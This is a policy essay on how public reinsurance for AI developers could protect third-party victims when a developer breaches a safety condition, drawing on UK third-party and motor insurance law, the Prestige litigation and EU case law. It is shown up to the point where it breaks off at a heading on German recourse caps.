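# Protecting victims when an AI developer breaches the conditions of public reinsurance

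## Who pays when an insured AI developer has broken the rules

Public reinsurance, also called a public backstop, is cover that a state sells or gives for losses above what private insurers and the industry concerned can bear. The United States set up such a scheme for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when private insurers began to exclude that risk. Since 2024 several writers have proposed one for AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. A state that takes on such losses will normally attach safety conditions to the cover. A developer might have to pass an outside safety evaluation before it releases a new model, or keep certain safeguards running.

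When a developer breaks a condition and then causes a disaster, the state may have reserved the right not to pay. But the injured need the money, and they did not sign the contract and probably knew nothing of the breach.

### How liability insurance and reinsurance work

In return for a yearly premium, a liability insurer pays the damages a firm legally owes when its products or operations injure someone, up to a maximum called the policy limit. The firm usually pays the first part of a loss itself (the deductible), and the insurer does not pay for kinds of loss that the policy lists as exclusions. The injured person, who has no part in the insurance contract, is called a third-party victim.

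The NAIC's *Reinsurance* (2024), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, describes reinsurance as a contract by which an insurer passes some of its risk to another company. The reinsurer has to pay only once the insurer owes something under the original policy, which matters when the insured AI developer has broken the rules.

For very large risks, several payers each cover a layer of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the American nuclear power industry as a model. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13bn, and the government backs the rest. The report sketches a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes and, as a rule of thumb, treats losses above $50bn as almost uninsurable in private markets. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for a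 company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in seeing this market grow. Trout's earlier article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), estimates that a single company could buy at most about $20bn of private cover.

Insurance also gives a firm less reason to prevent losses that someone else will bear, which economists call moral hazard. Trout lists the usual remedies: insurers leave part of the loss with the firm, base its premium on its record, monitor it, make cover depend on certain safety practices, and refuse claims when the firm has violated the policy's terms. A condition of cover is a duty the firm must meet to keep its protection.

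Trout and colleagues point out that a government can ask for security measures, transparency or premiums in return for committing in advance to cover the worst losses. They contrast this with the American terrorism insurance scheme, which they call a straight subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

### Why refusing to pay punishes the wrong people

In most kinds of insurance, the policyholder bears the loss after breaching a condition. If a warehouse owner disconnects the sprinklers in breach of the policy, for example, the insurer refuses to pay for a fire. Liability insurance is different because the payout is meant for the victims. If the insurer refuses the claim, the victims can sue the firm, but they bear part of the loss unless the firm can pay all the damages itself. If the insurer pays anyway and doesn't recover the money from the firm, the firm is no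 worse off than if it had complied.

Reinsurance makes this worse. Because a reinsurer owes only what the insurer below it owes, a private insurer with a good defence against a claim also releases everyone above it. A public reinsurer could therefore end up paying nothing in a national disaster without any official having decided that it should. (One plan for public AI cover avoids the private insurer altogether by having the state indemnify developers directly.)

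The Supreme Court of New Jersey dealt with a small-scale version of this problem in *Ambassador Insurance Company v. Montes* (1978). Joseph Satkin owned a tenement in Passaic, where a fire killed four people in May 1973. He was convicted of arson and felony murder, and the estate of an infant who died in the fire sued him. His liability insurer asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing, arguing that public policy forbids people to insure against the results of their own deliberate crimes.

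Justice Schreiber, writing for the court, accepted that letting people insure against the cost of their own crimes would remove the deterrent effect of that cost. But he held that this principle did not apply where the wrongdoer gained nothing and the insurance protected an innocent third person. The insurer had to pay up to its limit of $100,000 for each occurrence, and it then took over the victim's rights against Satkin. This transfer, called subrogation, gave the insurer a right of recourse, meaning that it could recover from Satkin what it had paid. Justice Pashman, concurring, saw little reason to deny cover that would protect the injured when the wrongdoer still faced both prison and liability for the damage.

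*Montes* does not settle the question for every policy, because the record showed no exclusion for intentional acts in the policy at issue. In 1986, in a dispute between Allstate and a driver it insured, the same court treated express exclusions for intentional wrongs as valid, in an opinion by Justice Clifford. A private insurer can therefore use an exclusion to avoid paying unless a statute prevents it, as compulsory motor insurance law does for certain policy terms. A state that drafts its own reinsurance contract has to decide whether to include such an exclusion.

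### Three rules for the same disaster

Invented figures make the choice easier to see. Suppose an AI system causes $60bn of damage to third parties and the courts hold its developer liable for all of it. The developer has $40bn in assets that creditors could reach. It also has public cover large enough to meet the entire loss, but it was in breach of a condition of that cover when the loss occurred. For simplicity, the example leaves out the private and industry layers that would sit beneath real public cover, as well as the premium the developer has already paid.

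Under denial, the state pays nothing. The victims sue, the developer goes bankrupt, and the victims share $40bn, or about 67 cents for each dollar of harm. Under unconditional payment, the state pays the victims $60bn and makes no claim on the developer. Under payment with recourse, the state pays the same $60bn, then pursues the developer for it and collects $40bn.

| Rule after a breach | Developer loses | Victims go short by | State bears |
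|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | $40bn | $20bn | $0 |
| Unconditional payment | $0 | $0 | $60bn |
| Payment with recourse | $40bn | $0 | $20bn |

The developer loses $40bn under both denial and recourse, so denial gives it no more reason to keep a costly safeguard. Denial saves the state $20bn, but victims receive $20bn less in compensation.

One possible argument for denying victims payment is that customers who know they might go unpaid will avoid careless firms. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that buyers who expect to bear some of the harm will take it into account in what they buy, which gives a firm a reason to reduce the risk. This doesn't work for bystanders, such as people whose hospital or power supply fails because of somebody else's AI system, because they aren't customers who can stop buying from the firm.

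A second argument for refusing the claim is that taxpayers did not break the condition either, and $20bn is a lot to ask of them. But a state probably could not hold to a refusal. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from the victims of a major disaster. If the state refuses the claim and later gives the victims the missing $20bn as emergency aid, everyone ends up in the same position as under recourse, probably after years of litigation.

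The more serious argument for denial is that the state may not collect what it is owed. The two rules cost the developer the same only if the state recovers the $40bn. A government might hesitate to bankrupt a company whose systems its own departments use, or might accept a settlement of $5bn to keep the company running. The developer would then lose $5bn and the state would bear $55bn, which is close to the result of unconditional payment. Under denial, the developer owes the debt to thousands of victims, so no official can forgive it. But denial leaves victims much worse off, and a statute requiring the state to pursue its claim could secure much of the same advantage.

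### What a breach costs the developer in advance

A firm decides about a safeguard before any disaster happens, so its decision depends on its expected bill, which is the size of its own loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose the safeguard keeps the yearly chance of the $60bn loss at 0.5%, and skipping it raises the chance to 1%. A developer that complies is covered and expects to pay nothing. Under either denial or enforceable recourse, a developer that skips the safeguard faces an expected bill of 1% of $40bn, or $400m a year. Under unconditional payment, the developer expects to pay nothing either way, so dropping even a cheap safeguard saves it money.

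The safeguard halves the annual chance of a $60bn loss, from 1% to 0.5%, so it prevents $300m of expected harm a year. The $400m penalty is larger than that, so a developer that weighs the costs would keep any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. The same would be true of any developer with at least $30bn to lose.

An uninsured developer that was liable for every loss it caused would have a weaker incentive to keep the safeguard. It would expect to pay $200m a year with the safeguard and $400m without it, a saving of only $200m. The insured developer's incentive is stronger because complying with the condition removes the whole bill. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found the same effect when he compared two liability rules. Proper care ends a firm's liability under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, but only makes payment less likely under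 strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. The incentive to take proper care is therefore stronger under negligence.

These sums assume that the state discovers every breach. They also count every loss during a breach, including losses the safeguard would not have prevented. If investigators could establish the breach only half the time, the expected bill would fall to $200m, below the value of the safeguard. This is a practical worry for AI systems. Trout and colleagues say the central difficulty of such claims is forensic, and warn that without mandatory records, such as logs of what the system received and did, a claims investigator has little to go on beyond the policyholder's account. A duty to keep those records may therefore matter as much as the safety conditions.

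### Why recourse stops at the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shavell's 1986 example is an injurer with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. He treats the larger liability exactly as he would treat one of $30,000, since he can lose no more than he has. In the standard model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, to reduce the probability of harm, *p(x)*. The socially best choice minimises *x* + *p(x)h*, where *h* is the harm. A firm with assets *y* smaller than *h* minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead. Each extra dollar of care reduces its expected liability by less than it reduces expected harm, so it takes too little care. It also takes up activities that it would avoid if it had to bear their full cost. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant, which could cause billions in losses, because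 the company has only $100 million to lose.

The same limit appears in the AI example if the possible loss is $600bn and everything else is unchanged. The safeguard now prevents $3bn of expected harm a year, but the expected penalty for skipping it is still $400m, because the developer still has only $40bn. If the safeguard costs $500m a year, the developer will drop it. Recourse does not help, because a $600bn claim against this firm can recover only $40bn, and denial has the same limit. A small developer with $5bn would face an expected penalty of just $50m under either rule.

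The number of developers unable to pay their victims depends on the size of the loss. Trout tested developers against a sudden liability of $20bn, using finances from mid-2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could have paid. Most of the smaller startups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases that might have survived by raising new money, if the disaster had not frightened off investors. These figures are old for this industry, but the reasoning still holds. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, and creditors can recover little of that in a bankruptcy, so a company with a market value of $300bn may have far less than that to pay its victims. Firms can also put assets out of victims' reach, as Shavell noted in 2005.

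A premium can give a firm a stronger incentive to take care than recourse can, because the firm pays it before the disaster and in proportion to the whole risk. In the original example, a fair premium for $60bn of cover would be $600m a year without the safeguard and $300m with it, so keeping the safeguard saves the developer exactly what it is worth to society. With a possible loss of $600bn, the saving would be $3bn, which again equals the safeguard's value to society. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Where it cannot, Shavell found in 2005, compulsory insurance tends to weaken the incentive to take care. A developer that secretly switches off a safeguard keeps paying the lower premium, and the only remaining financial penalty is recourse against its $40bn.

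Shavell's 1986 paper considers other tools for controlling the risk of harm that exceeds what a firm can pay: direct safety regulation, minimum assets for anyone who wants to carry on the activity, liability for parent companies and others with some control over the firm, and criminal penalties. The paper treats compensating victims as a separate problem. Victims can carry their own insurance, or a public fund can pay them, without changing what the injurer owes.

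## From 1930: victims gain a claim on the insurer of a bankrupt wrongdoer

Before 1930, a person in England could win damages from an insured company and then see the insurance money go to the company's other creditors. The leading case was *Re Harrington Motor Co Ltd, Ex parte Chaplin*, in which the claimant had been hurt in a road accident and had a judgment against a motor company. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Chaplin v. Harrington Motor Company (In Liquidation)* (1927), the company's insurers had run its defence and were planning an appeal when the company went into liquidation. They dropped the appeal and paid the damages to the liquidator, the person who gathers a failed company's assets and shares them out. The liquidator added the money to the pool for all the creditors, and Mr Justice Eve held that he was right to do so because the claimant had no better right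 to it than any other creditor.

Suppose such a company owed the victim £500 and other people £4,500, and its only asset was the £500 from its insurer. Each creditor would receive 10% of what they were owed. The victim would get £50, and the other creditors would share the remaining £450, even though the insurer paid only because the victim had been run over.

Sir William Jowitt, the Attorney-General, described what was evidently the same case to the House of Commons in October 1929 (Hansard, 1929). He added that the victim would have had no share at all if the liquidation had begun before the judgment. Jowitt also said that one of the judges had suggested that the creditors of a man of doubtful solvency should hope he would run into the most expensive thing he could see.

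### What the 1930 Act transferred

Parliament responded with the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930. When an insured person went bankrupt, or an insured company went into winding-up or receivership, the insured's rights against the insurer for its liability to a victim passed to that victim, so the money no longer entered the common pool. A victim's right to claim from the wrongdoer's insurer is called direct action. Jowitt told the Commons that he had borrowed the wording from a law that already gave injured workers such a claim when their employer failed.

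Several rules protected the transfer. An insurer could not write a policy that ended, or changed its terms, when the insured became insolvent. Once a bankruptcy or winding-up had begun, the insurer and the insured could not reduce the victim's rights by a settlement. The victim could also demand information about the policy and inspect it. If the policy covered only part of the damages, the victim could still claim the rest from the insured.

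The Act did not cover reinsurance, because it excluded any liability that the insured had taken on as an insurer under another contract. The Insolvency Service's *Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 1930* (1995), a manual for British insolvency officials, gives the same reading. A victim of a bankrupt wrongdoer could pursue the wrongdoer's insurer, but the Act gave no claim on that insurer's reinsurer, which is the position a public AI reinsurer would occupy.

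### Why a breach still defeated the claim

Under the Act, the victim received only the rights that the insured had against the insurer, so an insurer with a good reason to refuse its customer could refuse the victim for the same reason.

MPs foresaw this problem. One described a man and his daughter whom a motorist had knocked down and left on the road. They won more than £2,000 in damages and costs, but the motorist filed for bankruptcy. His insurer refused to pay on several technical grounds, first that he had been driving without a licence. The bill would have given the father and daughter only the motorist's own claim on the insurer, so the insurer could have raised the same objections against them.

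Mr Atkinson, the member for Altrincham, described a driver who had answered "No" to a question about defective eyesight on his insurance application. He was shortsighted but saw perfectly with his glasses. After he killed one man and badly injured another, the insurer found out and refused the claim, and the victims received nothing. Atkinson warned that compulsory insurance would disappoint everyone unless Parliament also decided how far insurers could avoid paying by relying on conditions that were unfair to the injured.

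Another member concluded that only the state could solve the problem, by collecting the premium itself when it issued a driving licence. But a state insurer that kept the ordinary contractual defences would protect victims no better than a private insurer did. The same is true for AI. If the state may refuse to pay a developer that disabled a safeguard, victims who take over that developer's rights are no better off than when cover is denied in the earlier $60bn example.

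### Pay-first clauses

Shipping insurers found a term that could defeat the transferred claim even when the insured had broken no rule. Shipowners insure much of their liability through Protection and Indemnity clubs, mutual associations whose members cover one another's losses. Many clubs promised to reimburse a member only for claims the member had already paid. A bankrupt shipowner cannot pay its victims, so the club owes nothing.

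The House of Lords upheld these clauses in two joined cases, *The Fanti* and *The Padre Island*, reported in 1991. Cargo owners had claims against insolvent shipowners and tried to collect from the clubs under the 1930 Act. The trial judges had disagreed, and the Court of Appeal had sided with the cargo owners. The Lords held that a club owed nothing until the member had paid, and that the cargo owners had acquired no greater rights than the members had. The 1930 Act voided terms that changed the contract when the insured became insolvent, but it did not void pay-first clauses, because they apply to every member at all times, even though only an insolvent member is unable to meet them.

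The clubs argued that each member insures all the others and should be able to assume that they are financially sound. Jonathan Mance, then a High Court judge, questioned that justification in a 1995 article. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, worried in 2001 that insurers outside the clubs were adopting the clauses too.

### What the 2010 Act changed

The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 replaced the 1930 Act and removed two obstacles. The first was that a victim had to establish the insured's liability in one case before suing the insurer in another, which could mean litigating against a company that had already collapsed. The new Act lets a victim sue the insurer at once and settle every question in the same proceedings.

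The second change banned pay-first clauses, except in marine insurance, where the ban covers only claims for death and personal injury. The Law Commission had recommended that exception to avoid interfering with international negotiations over marine liability.

The exception determined the outcome of a case in November 2025. The *Solomon Trader* had run aground in the Solomon Islands in 2019, and the ship's owner and the owner's club won an arbitration award against the company that had chartered it. With costs and interest, the award had grown to more than $47m, and the charterer was in liquidation. The charterer's insurer, MS Amlin, relied on a pay-first clause in section 30.13 of the policy's general terms, among the provisions on claims.

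In the Court of Appeal's *MS Amlin v. King Trader Ltd* (2025), the owner and its club argued that the pay-first clause contradicted the policy's central promise to indemnify the charterer, and that it was an onerous term nobody had fairly brought to the charterer's attention. Sir Geoffrey Vos rejected both arguments, and the insurer won. The losing side included a shipowners' club, the kind of insurer that had defended pay-first clauses in the House of Lords.

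The 2010 Act still works by transferring the insured's rights to the victim. Apart from the conditions the Act specifically overrides, the victim gets only the rights the wrongdoer had, so a breached safety condition can still defeat the claim. Motor insurance is different because a separate statute requires the insurer to pay the victim even when it could have refused to pay its own customer.

### The *Prestige*

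A direct claim can also fail because insurer and victim disagree about where to bring it. The tanker *Prestige*, carrying 70,000 tonnes of fuel oil, broke in two and sank off Spain in November 2002, polluting the Spanish and French coasts. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association (the London Club) insured the ship for up to $1bn, according to the law firm HFW's *Prestige sinks arbitration agreement floats*. The policy had a pay-first clause and required arbitration in London, with disputes decided by privately appointed arbitrators instead of a court.

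Spain and France claimed against the club in the Spanish courts, and the club began an arbitration in London. In 2013 the arbitrator, Alastair Schaff, found that the two states had to arbitrate any claim against the club, although they had never signed the policy. He also found that the club owed them nothing until the shipowners had paid. The UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*, a summary of the later litigation, sets out both findings.

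The Spanish courts ruled the other way. In 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain and the club to pay more than €1.5bn to Spain, France, the Galician authorities and 269 other claimants (Insurance Journal, 2018). In March 2019 a Spanish court allowed the claimants to enforce about €855m against the club.

Spain then tried to collect in England under European rules that still applied because the events came before Brexit. The English High Court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In June 2022, that court sided with Spain, ruling that the London arbitration could not block recognition of the Spanish judgment, as Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022) reported.

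Spain still lost in the Court of Appeal. In *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024), the judges accepted that the EU ruling bound them. But they held that Schaff's awards had already settled the matter between the parties, and that enforcing a judgment that contradicted those awards would be against English public policy. They described the pay-first clause as undoubtedly binding on Spain and France. In May 2025 the Supreme Court refused Spain permission to appeal, on the ground that it had no jurisdiction to hear a second appeal.

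The club also sought compensation from Spain and France for suing in court instead of arbitrating, and in 2023 two arbitrators ordered them to pay it. The Court of Appeal cancelled those orders in 2024, partly because they could have had unpredictable effects if Spain enforced its judgment in another country. The UK Supreme Court heard the club's appeal in June 2026 and allowed it on October 28. The ruling opens with the principle that a third party cannot take the benefits of a contract without its burdens, according to González's *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* (2026). El Español's *El Supremo de Reino Unido reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora* (2026) reported that the court did not fix the amount of compensation.

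Spain therefore cannot collect the €855m in England, 24 years after the spill, and faces a bill from the insurer it sued. Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* described the result as greater protection for London insurers against claimants who ignore arbitration clauses and sue abroad. González (2026) reported a week later, in *La última sentencia del Prestige blinda a la industria*, that British insurers and shipowners welcomed the result.

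### What a claim on a public AI reinsurer would need

A state that wanted victims to be paid despite a developer's breach would need more than a copy of the 1930 Act. The Act applied only after insolvency, and an AI developer might fight its victims in court for years before becoming insolvent. The Act also did not cover reinsurance. A new statute would have to let victims claim from the state itself, even if the developer was solvent or its private insurer had a defence. States often have immunity from lawsuits, so the statute would also have to waive it.

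The central clause would set out which defences the state could use against victims. The state should be able to argue that the developer was not liable, for example because somebody else's system caused the damage. An insurer can do the same under the 2010 Act, as the High Court explained in *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017). But the state could not use the developer's conduct towards it to defeat a victim's claim. If the statute mentioned only breaches of safety conditions, it would miss the shortsighted driver's problem. A developer might have overstated its test results when it applied for cover, and the state could then argue that the contract was void from the start. Late notice of an incident or an unpaid premium would raise the same difficulty.

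The *RoadPeace* judgment quotes an opinion on drunk driving by an advocate general, who advises the EU's Court of Justice. He considered it entirely conceivable for an insurer to owe more to the victim than to its own customer, and thought the insurer could then have a right of recourse against the driver. Payment with recourse would apply the same idea to AI.

The *Prestige* case suggests giving victims a right under the statute itself, with a named court to hear their claims. Victims of an AI disaster may live in many countries, and if their right comes from the reinsurance contract, a court may hold them to its arbitration clause. A statutory right would be harder to defeat in that way. The 1930 Act's ban on late settlements is also worth copying, because a government that wants to keep a developer in business might otherwise agree with the developer to reduce the cover after the damage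 is done.

The clubs' old argument has some force against this if the industry pays for a layer of the cover. Careful developers would then be paying for a careless one's breaches, and they could fairly ask for the power to inspect it or keep it out of the pool. They have a much weaker case for making the careless developer's victims bear the loss, because the victims could not check on the developer.

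## From 1934: motor insurers must pay victims and may then recover from the policyholder

The Road Traffic Act 1930 required British motorists to insure against injuring other people, but it left insurers free to use most of their contractual defences. If a driver broke a term of his policy, the person he injured might therefore get nothing. The Road Traffic Act 1934 fixed much of this problem by requiring the insurer to pay a victim who had won a judgment against the driver, even if the insurer could have refused to pay the driver himself. The insurer could then recover the money from the driver.

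Parliament restated the rule in 1960, 1972 and 1988. i-law's *Third party victim's right of direct action against insurers*, a chapter of a legal textbook, traces the current version, section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, back to the 1934 Act. British motor law has therefore used payment with recourse for more than 90 years.

### One claim from policy to recourse

Suppose a motorist called Harris buys a policy that gives no cover while his car is unroadworthy. He ignores his worn brakes and hits a cyclist, who wins £2m in damages. Under ordinary contract law the insurer would rely on the exclusion and refuse to pay, and the cyclist could recover only what Harris himself had.

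Section 148 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (1988) removes that exclusion for the cyclist. It cancels policy restrictions based on listed matters, including the driver's age or health, the condition of the vehicle and the number of people in it. The cyclist must make sure that the insurer learns of the lawsuit within seven days of its start. After the judgment, *Road Traffic Act 1988, Section 151* (1988) obliges the insurer to pay all the damages for the injury, with interest and legal costs, even if it has the right to cancel the policy or has already cancelled it.

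The insurer can then reclaim the whole £2m from Harris, because it paid only on account of section 148. It can also reclaim everything if its only objection was that the driver had no licence. In other cases it can reclaim whatever it paid beyond what it would have owed under the contract, which is the full amount if the contract allowed it to refuse the claim entirely. If the policy did not insure the driver, the insurer can reclaim the money from the driver or from an insured person who allowed the driving.

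The rule is less generous for damage to property. The insurer must pay at most £1.2m per accident, which victims share in proportion to their losses. If an accident caused £3m of property damage, each owner would receive 40% of their loss. In an AI disaster that shut down hospitals or payment systems, most of the loss might be financial. A state that copied the motor rule would have to decide whether injured people should be paid first, and whether a limit for other losses should apply to each victim or to the whole event.

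Regulations made in 2002 also let a victim sue a motor insurer directly, without first winning a case against the driver. In *RoadPeace*, a road victims' charity complained to the High Court that these regulations allowed an insurer to use its customer's breaches against an innocent victim. So a quicker route to payment can bring back defences that an older statute removed, unless the legislature excludes them from both routes.

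### Breaches that can still count against the victim

Under the 1988 Act, the effect of a breach depends on what the motorist did and when the insurer acted on it. The table shows the current law in Great Britain for victims with personal injuries.

| What went wrong | Must the insurer pay? | Recourse |
|---|---|---|
| The driver had no licence | Yes | The whole sum, from the insured driver |
| The car was unroadworthy or overloaded, or the driver was unfit | Yes | The whole sum, from the insured person |
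| The policyholder broke a condition after the accident, for example by reporting it late | Yes | Only if the policy provides for it |
| Somebody outside the policy was driving | Yes, unless the victim was a passenger who knew or had reason to believe that the vehicle was stolen | From the driver, or an insured person who allowed the driving |
| The policyholder lied to obtain the policy | Yes, unless the insurer obtained a court declaration before the accident | Whatever the insurer would not have owed under the contract |
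| The car was in use for a purpose outside the policy | Not under section 151 | None needed under section 151 |

Section 151 still does not require the insurer to pay when a motorist drives for a purpose the policy does not cover, such as delivering parcels on a policy limited to social and domestic driving. The section applies only to a liability that the policy's terms cover, and purpose is not on the list in section 148. *RoadPeace* included a challenge to this gap as well. Victims in this position usually have to rely on the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which the insurance industry finances to compensate people hurt by uninsured or untraced drivers.

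Public AI reinsurance could create the same gap through how it defines its coverage. Suppose the state insures "models that have passed an outside evaluation" and a developer releases one that has not. The model was never covered, so the developer has not breached a condition of cover, and a statute that only stops the state from refusing to pay because of a breach would not help the victims. It would be safer to cover all of a developer's systems, make the evaluation a duty, and let the state recover its payments from a developer that breaches that duty.

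### False statements on the application form

The 1934 Act would not have solved the problem of Mr Atkinson's shortsighted driver. His insurer objected to a false answer that had led it to sell the policy, and the Act still let insurers escape payment in that situation. Section 152 of the 1988 Act kept this exception. An insurer could ask a court to declare that it was entitled to avoid the policy, meaning to treat it as if it had never existed, because the customer had concealed or misstated an important fact. The insurer could start that action before the victim sued or up to three months afterwards, as Crown Office Chambers' *The Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019* (2019) explains. If the court granted the declaration, the insurer owed nothing under section 151.

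This gave an insurer a reason to collect the premium without checking the customer's answers, and to look for a mistake on the form only if a serious accident led to a claim large enough to justify an investigation.

In *Fidelidade* (C-287/16), a Portuguese case from 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an insurer whose policy was void because the customer had lied about who owned and usually drove the vehicle could not rely on this against a third-party victim. In *Motor insurance the death of a declaration*, the barristers' chambers 12KBW wrote that British declarations obtained after an accident were therefore contrary to EU law. The government changed section 152 from November 1, 2019, to correct failures of national law to comply with EU law, according to the official *Explanatory Note* to the regulations.

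An insurer now avoids the duty to pay victims only if it obtained its declaration before the accident. The new rule did not affect declarations that insurers already had. In *Road Traffic Act amendment laid before Parliament* (2019), the law firm Keoghs told insurers to get any outstanding declarations by October 31.

The change moves the cost of careless checking to the insurer, the party able to check. The same timing rule would suit public AI reinsurance. If the state discovered a false statement before a disaster, it could cancel cover after giving notice, but it would have to pay the victims of any disaster that happened before the cancellation took effect. Officials would have good reason to examine the developer's evidence before signing the contract.

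### How EU law separated the victim from the contract

An EU directive of 1983 set out the principle behind these changes, that certain exclusion clauses should have effect only between the insurer and the person responsible for the accident. The current version, Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009), makes exclusions void against victims if they concern drivers without permission to use the vehicle, drivers without a licence, or drivers who break the legal requirements on the vehicle's condition and safety. An insurer can still rely on the first exclusion against a passenger who got in voluntarily, if it proves that the passenger knew the vehicle was stolen. It cannot refuse to compensate a passenger on the ground that he knew or should have known that the driver was drunk.

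The Court of Justice has read this list as illustrating a wider rule. In *Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996), which concerned a drunk driver in Spain, the court held that the insurer had to pay the victims even though drunkenness was not among the three exclusions. The contract could, however, let the insurer recover the money from the driver. Most of the other cases concern victims who were also at fault or were themselves the policyholder.

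In *Candolin* (2005), passengers in Finland had travelled with a drunk driver, and one of them owned the car. The court held that national law could not use a general rule about passengers' contribution to their own injuries to deny them compensation or reduce it disproportionately. National courts could reduce the amount only in exceptional circumstances, after assessing the individual case.

In *Churchill Insurance Company Limited v Benjamin Wilkinson* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered insurers' claims against policyholders that cancelled the victims' compensation. Benjamin Wilkinson had let a friend drive a car that Wilkinson was insured to drive but the friend was not. The friend crashed, and Wilkinson was severely injured as a passenger. Churchill, the insurer, accepted that it owed him compensation but claimed the same amount back because he had allowed the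 friend to drive. Tracy Evans was in the same position after she let a friend drive her motorcycle with her on the back.

The two trial courts had disagreed, so the English Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The Court of Justice replied that national law could not automatically take away an injured passenger's compensation in this way, even when the passenger knew that the driver had no insurance. Under motor law, an insurer may recover from a wrongdoer, but not when the wrongdoer is the person whom the insurance has to compensate.

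The court went further in September 2024, in a French case (C-236/23). A policyholder had lied about who usually drove the car and was later injured in it as a passenger. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse* reported that the insurer could not rely on the false declaration even against the policyholder who made it, unless the victim had abused the law. The ruling also barred the insurer from reclaiming the full amount it paid to such a victim. Il Sole 24 Ore's commentary *Traffic Accidents* called this unfair because the cost could fall on an insured owner who knew nothing of the lie. It added that the court had left open whether an insurer could recover part of the money or write a right of recourse into the contract.

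An insurer that suspects a passenger knew the vehicle was stolen must prove it. According to Castellaneta's *Traffic accidents compensation blockable if victim knew he was in a stolen*, the Court of Justice confirmed this in April 2025 and told national courts to disregard the Italian Supreme Court's contrary approach. The burden makes sense because an insurer has investigators, while an injured passenger may remember nothing of the journey.

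These rulings go further than an AI scheme would need to. Most people harmed by a failing AI system would be strangers to the developer, as a pedestrian is to a driver. But a business that uses the system might be named as an insured party in the developer's contract, switch off a safeguard and then suffer a loss itself. Protecting that business as if it were an injured passenger would remove much of its reason to keep the safeguard on. A statute could limit full protection to individuals and to businesses that had no control over the breach.

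### A recovery action that has lasted decades

On August 30, 1998, a motorcycle and another vehicle collided in Italy, killing the motorcycle's rider and passenger. The passenger owned the motorcycle and held the insurance policy. The motorcycle was designed to carry only one person, and the policy excluded unlawful passengers.

Italian law already had a pay-then-recover rule, in a 1969 statute. An insurer could not rely on the contract to refuse or reduce payment to an injured person, up to the policy limit, but it could then recover from the policyholder whatever the contract would have let it withhold. The insurer, now called Cattolica, argued that the dead man's relatives had inherited his debts along with their claim, and wanted them to repay the compensation they had received for his death.

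The relatives lost repeatedly, and in 2020 an appeal court ordered them to return what they had received and set the rest of their compensation against the insurer's claim. They did not argue that the exclusion clause was void against them under EU law until they returned to the Italian Supreme Court. Italian procedure did not allow a new argument so late, so the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required an exception (C-17/25).

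In April 2026, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised that the earlier judgments could stand unless Italian procedure had made it excessively difficult for the relatives to raise the point in time. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) explains that judges must sometimes reopen unfair consumer contracts on their own initiative because the law aims to drive unfair terms out of use. Motor insurance law has a different aim. An insurer may keep an exclusion for illegal passengers in its policies and rely on it against the policyholder, provided the clause does not reduce what a victim receives. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court.

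Emiliou also observed that a typical road victim does not know who the insurer is, let alone what its policy contains. This is a good reason to keep victims out of the recourse action. A person whose hospital lost power because of an AI system should not have to know which safety evaluation the developer failed, or object to a reinsurance clause at the right stage of a trial.

### When the policy disappears after the crash

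Daniel Colley suffered catastrophic injuries in March 2015 as a passenger in a car driven by Dylan Shuker. Shuker's father had taken out the insurance, wrongly stating that he was the car's registered keeper and that only he and his partner would drive it. Shuker had no valid licence and was not insured to drive the car, and Colley knew this when he got in. Every later court assumed that Shuker could not pay any significant award.

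Colley could normally have claimed on the father's insurer under section 151, because the car was not stolen. But 15 months after the crash the insurer obtained a declaration that it could avoid the policy for misrepresentation. Colley then sued the insurer, and a judge struck out the claim in 2019. The old section 152 clearly protected the insurer. It conflicted with the EU directive, but a directive imposes duties on states and cannot be enforced against a private company.

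The MIB was the next possible payer. Its agreement with the government excluded passengers who knew the driver had no insurance, so Colley relied on EU law instead. The MIB accepted that it counted as part of the state for this purpose, but argued that it had to compensate only victims of unidentified vehicles and of vehicles with no policy at the time of the accident, and this car had had one.

Colley therefore risked getting no money from either the insurer or the MIB. The insurer treated the policy as if it had never existed, and the MIB pointed out that it had existed on the day of the accident. Seven years later, before any court had assessed his damages, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Colley v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (2022) that the MIB had to pay. The government had failed to ensure that insurance covered him, so the MIB, as the body responsible for filling gaps in compulsory insurance,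 had to make up for that failure. Someone injured in the same circumstances after October 2019 could claim on the insurer, because a declaration obtained after the crash no longer has any effect.

A public fund for AI victims could create the same gap if its duty to pay depended on whether the developer had insurance. The fund and the reinsurer could then argue for years about whether a cancelled contract counted as insurance. Instead, the fund should have to pay any victim whose valid claim is still unpaid by a fixed date. The two bodies can settle afterwards which of them bears the cost.

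### The German cap on recourse

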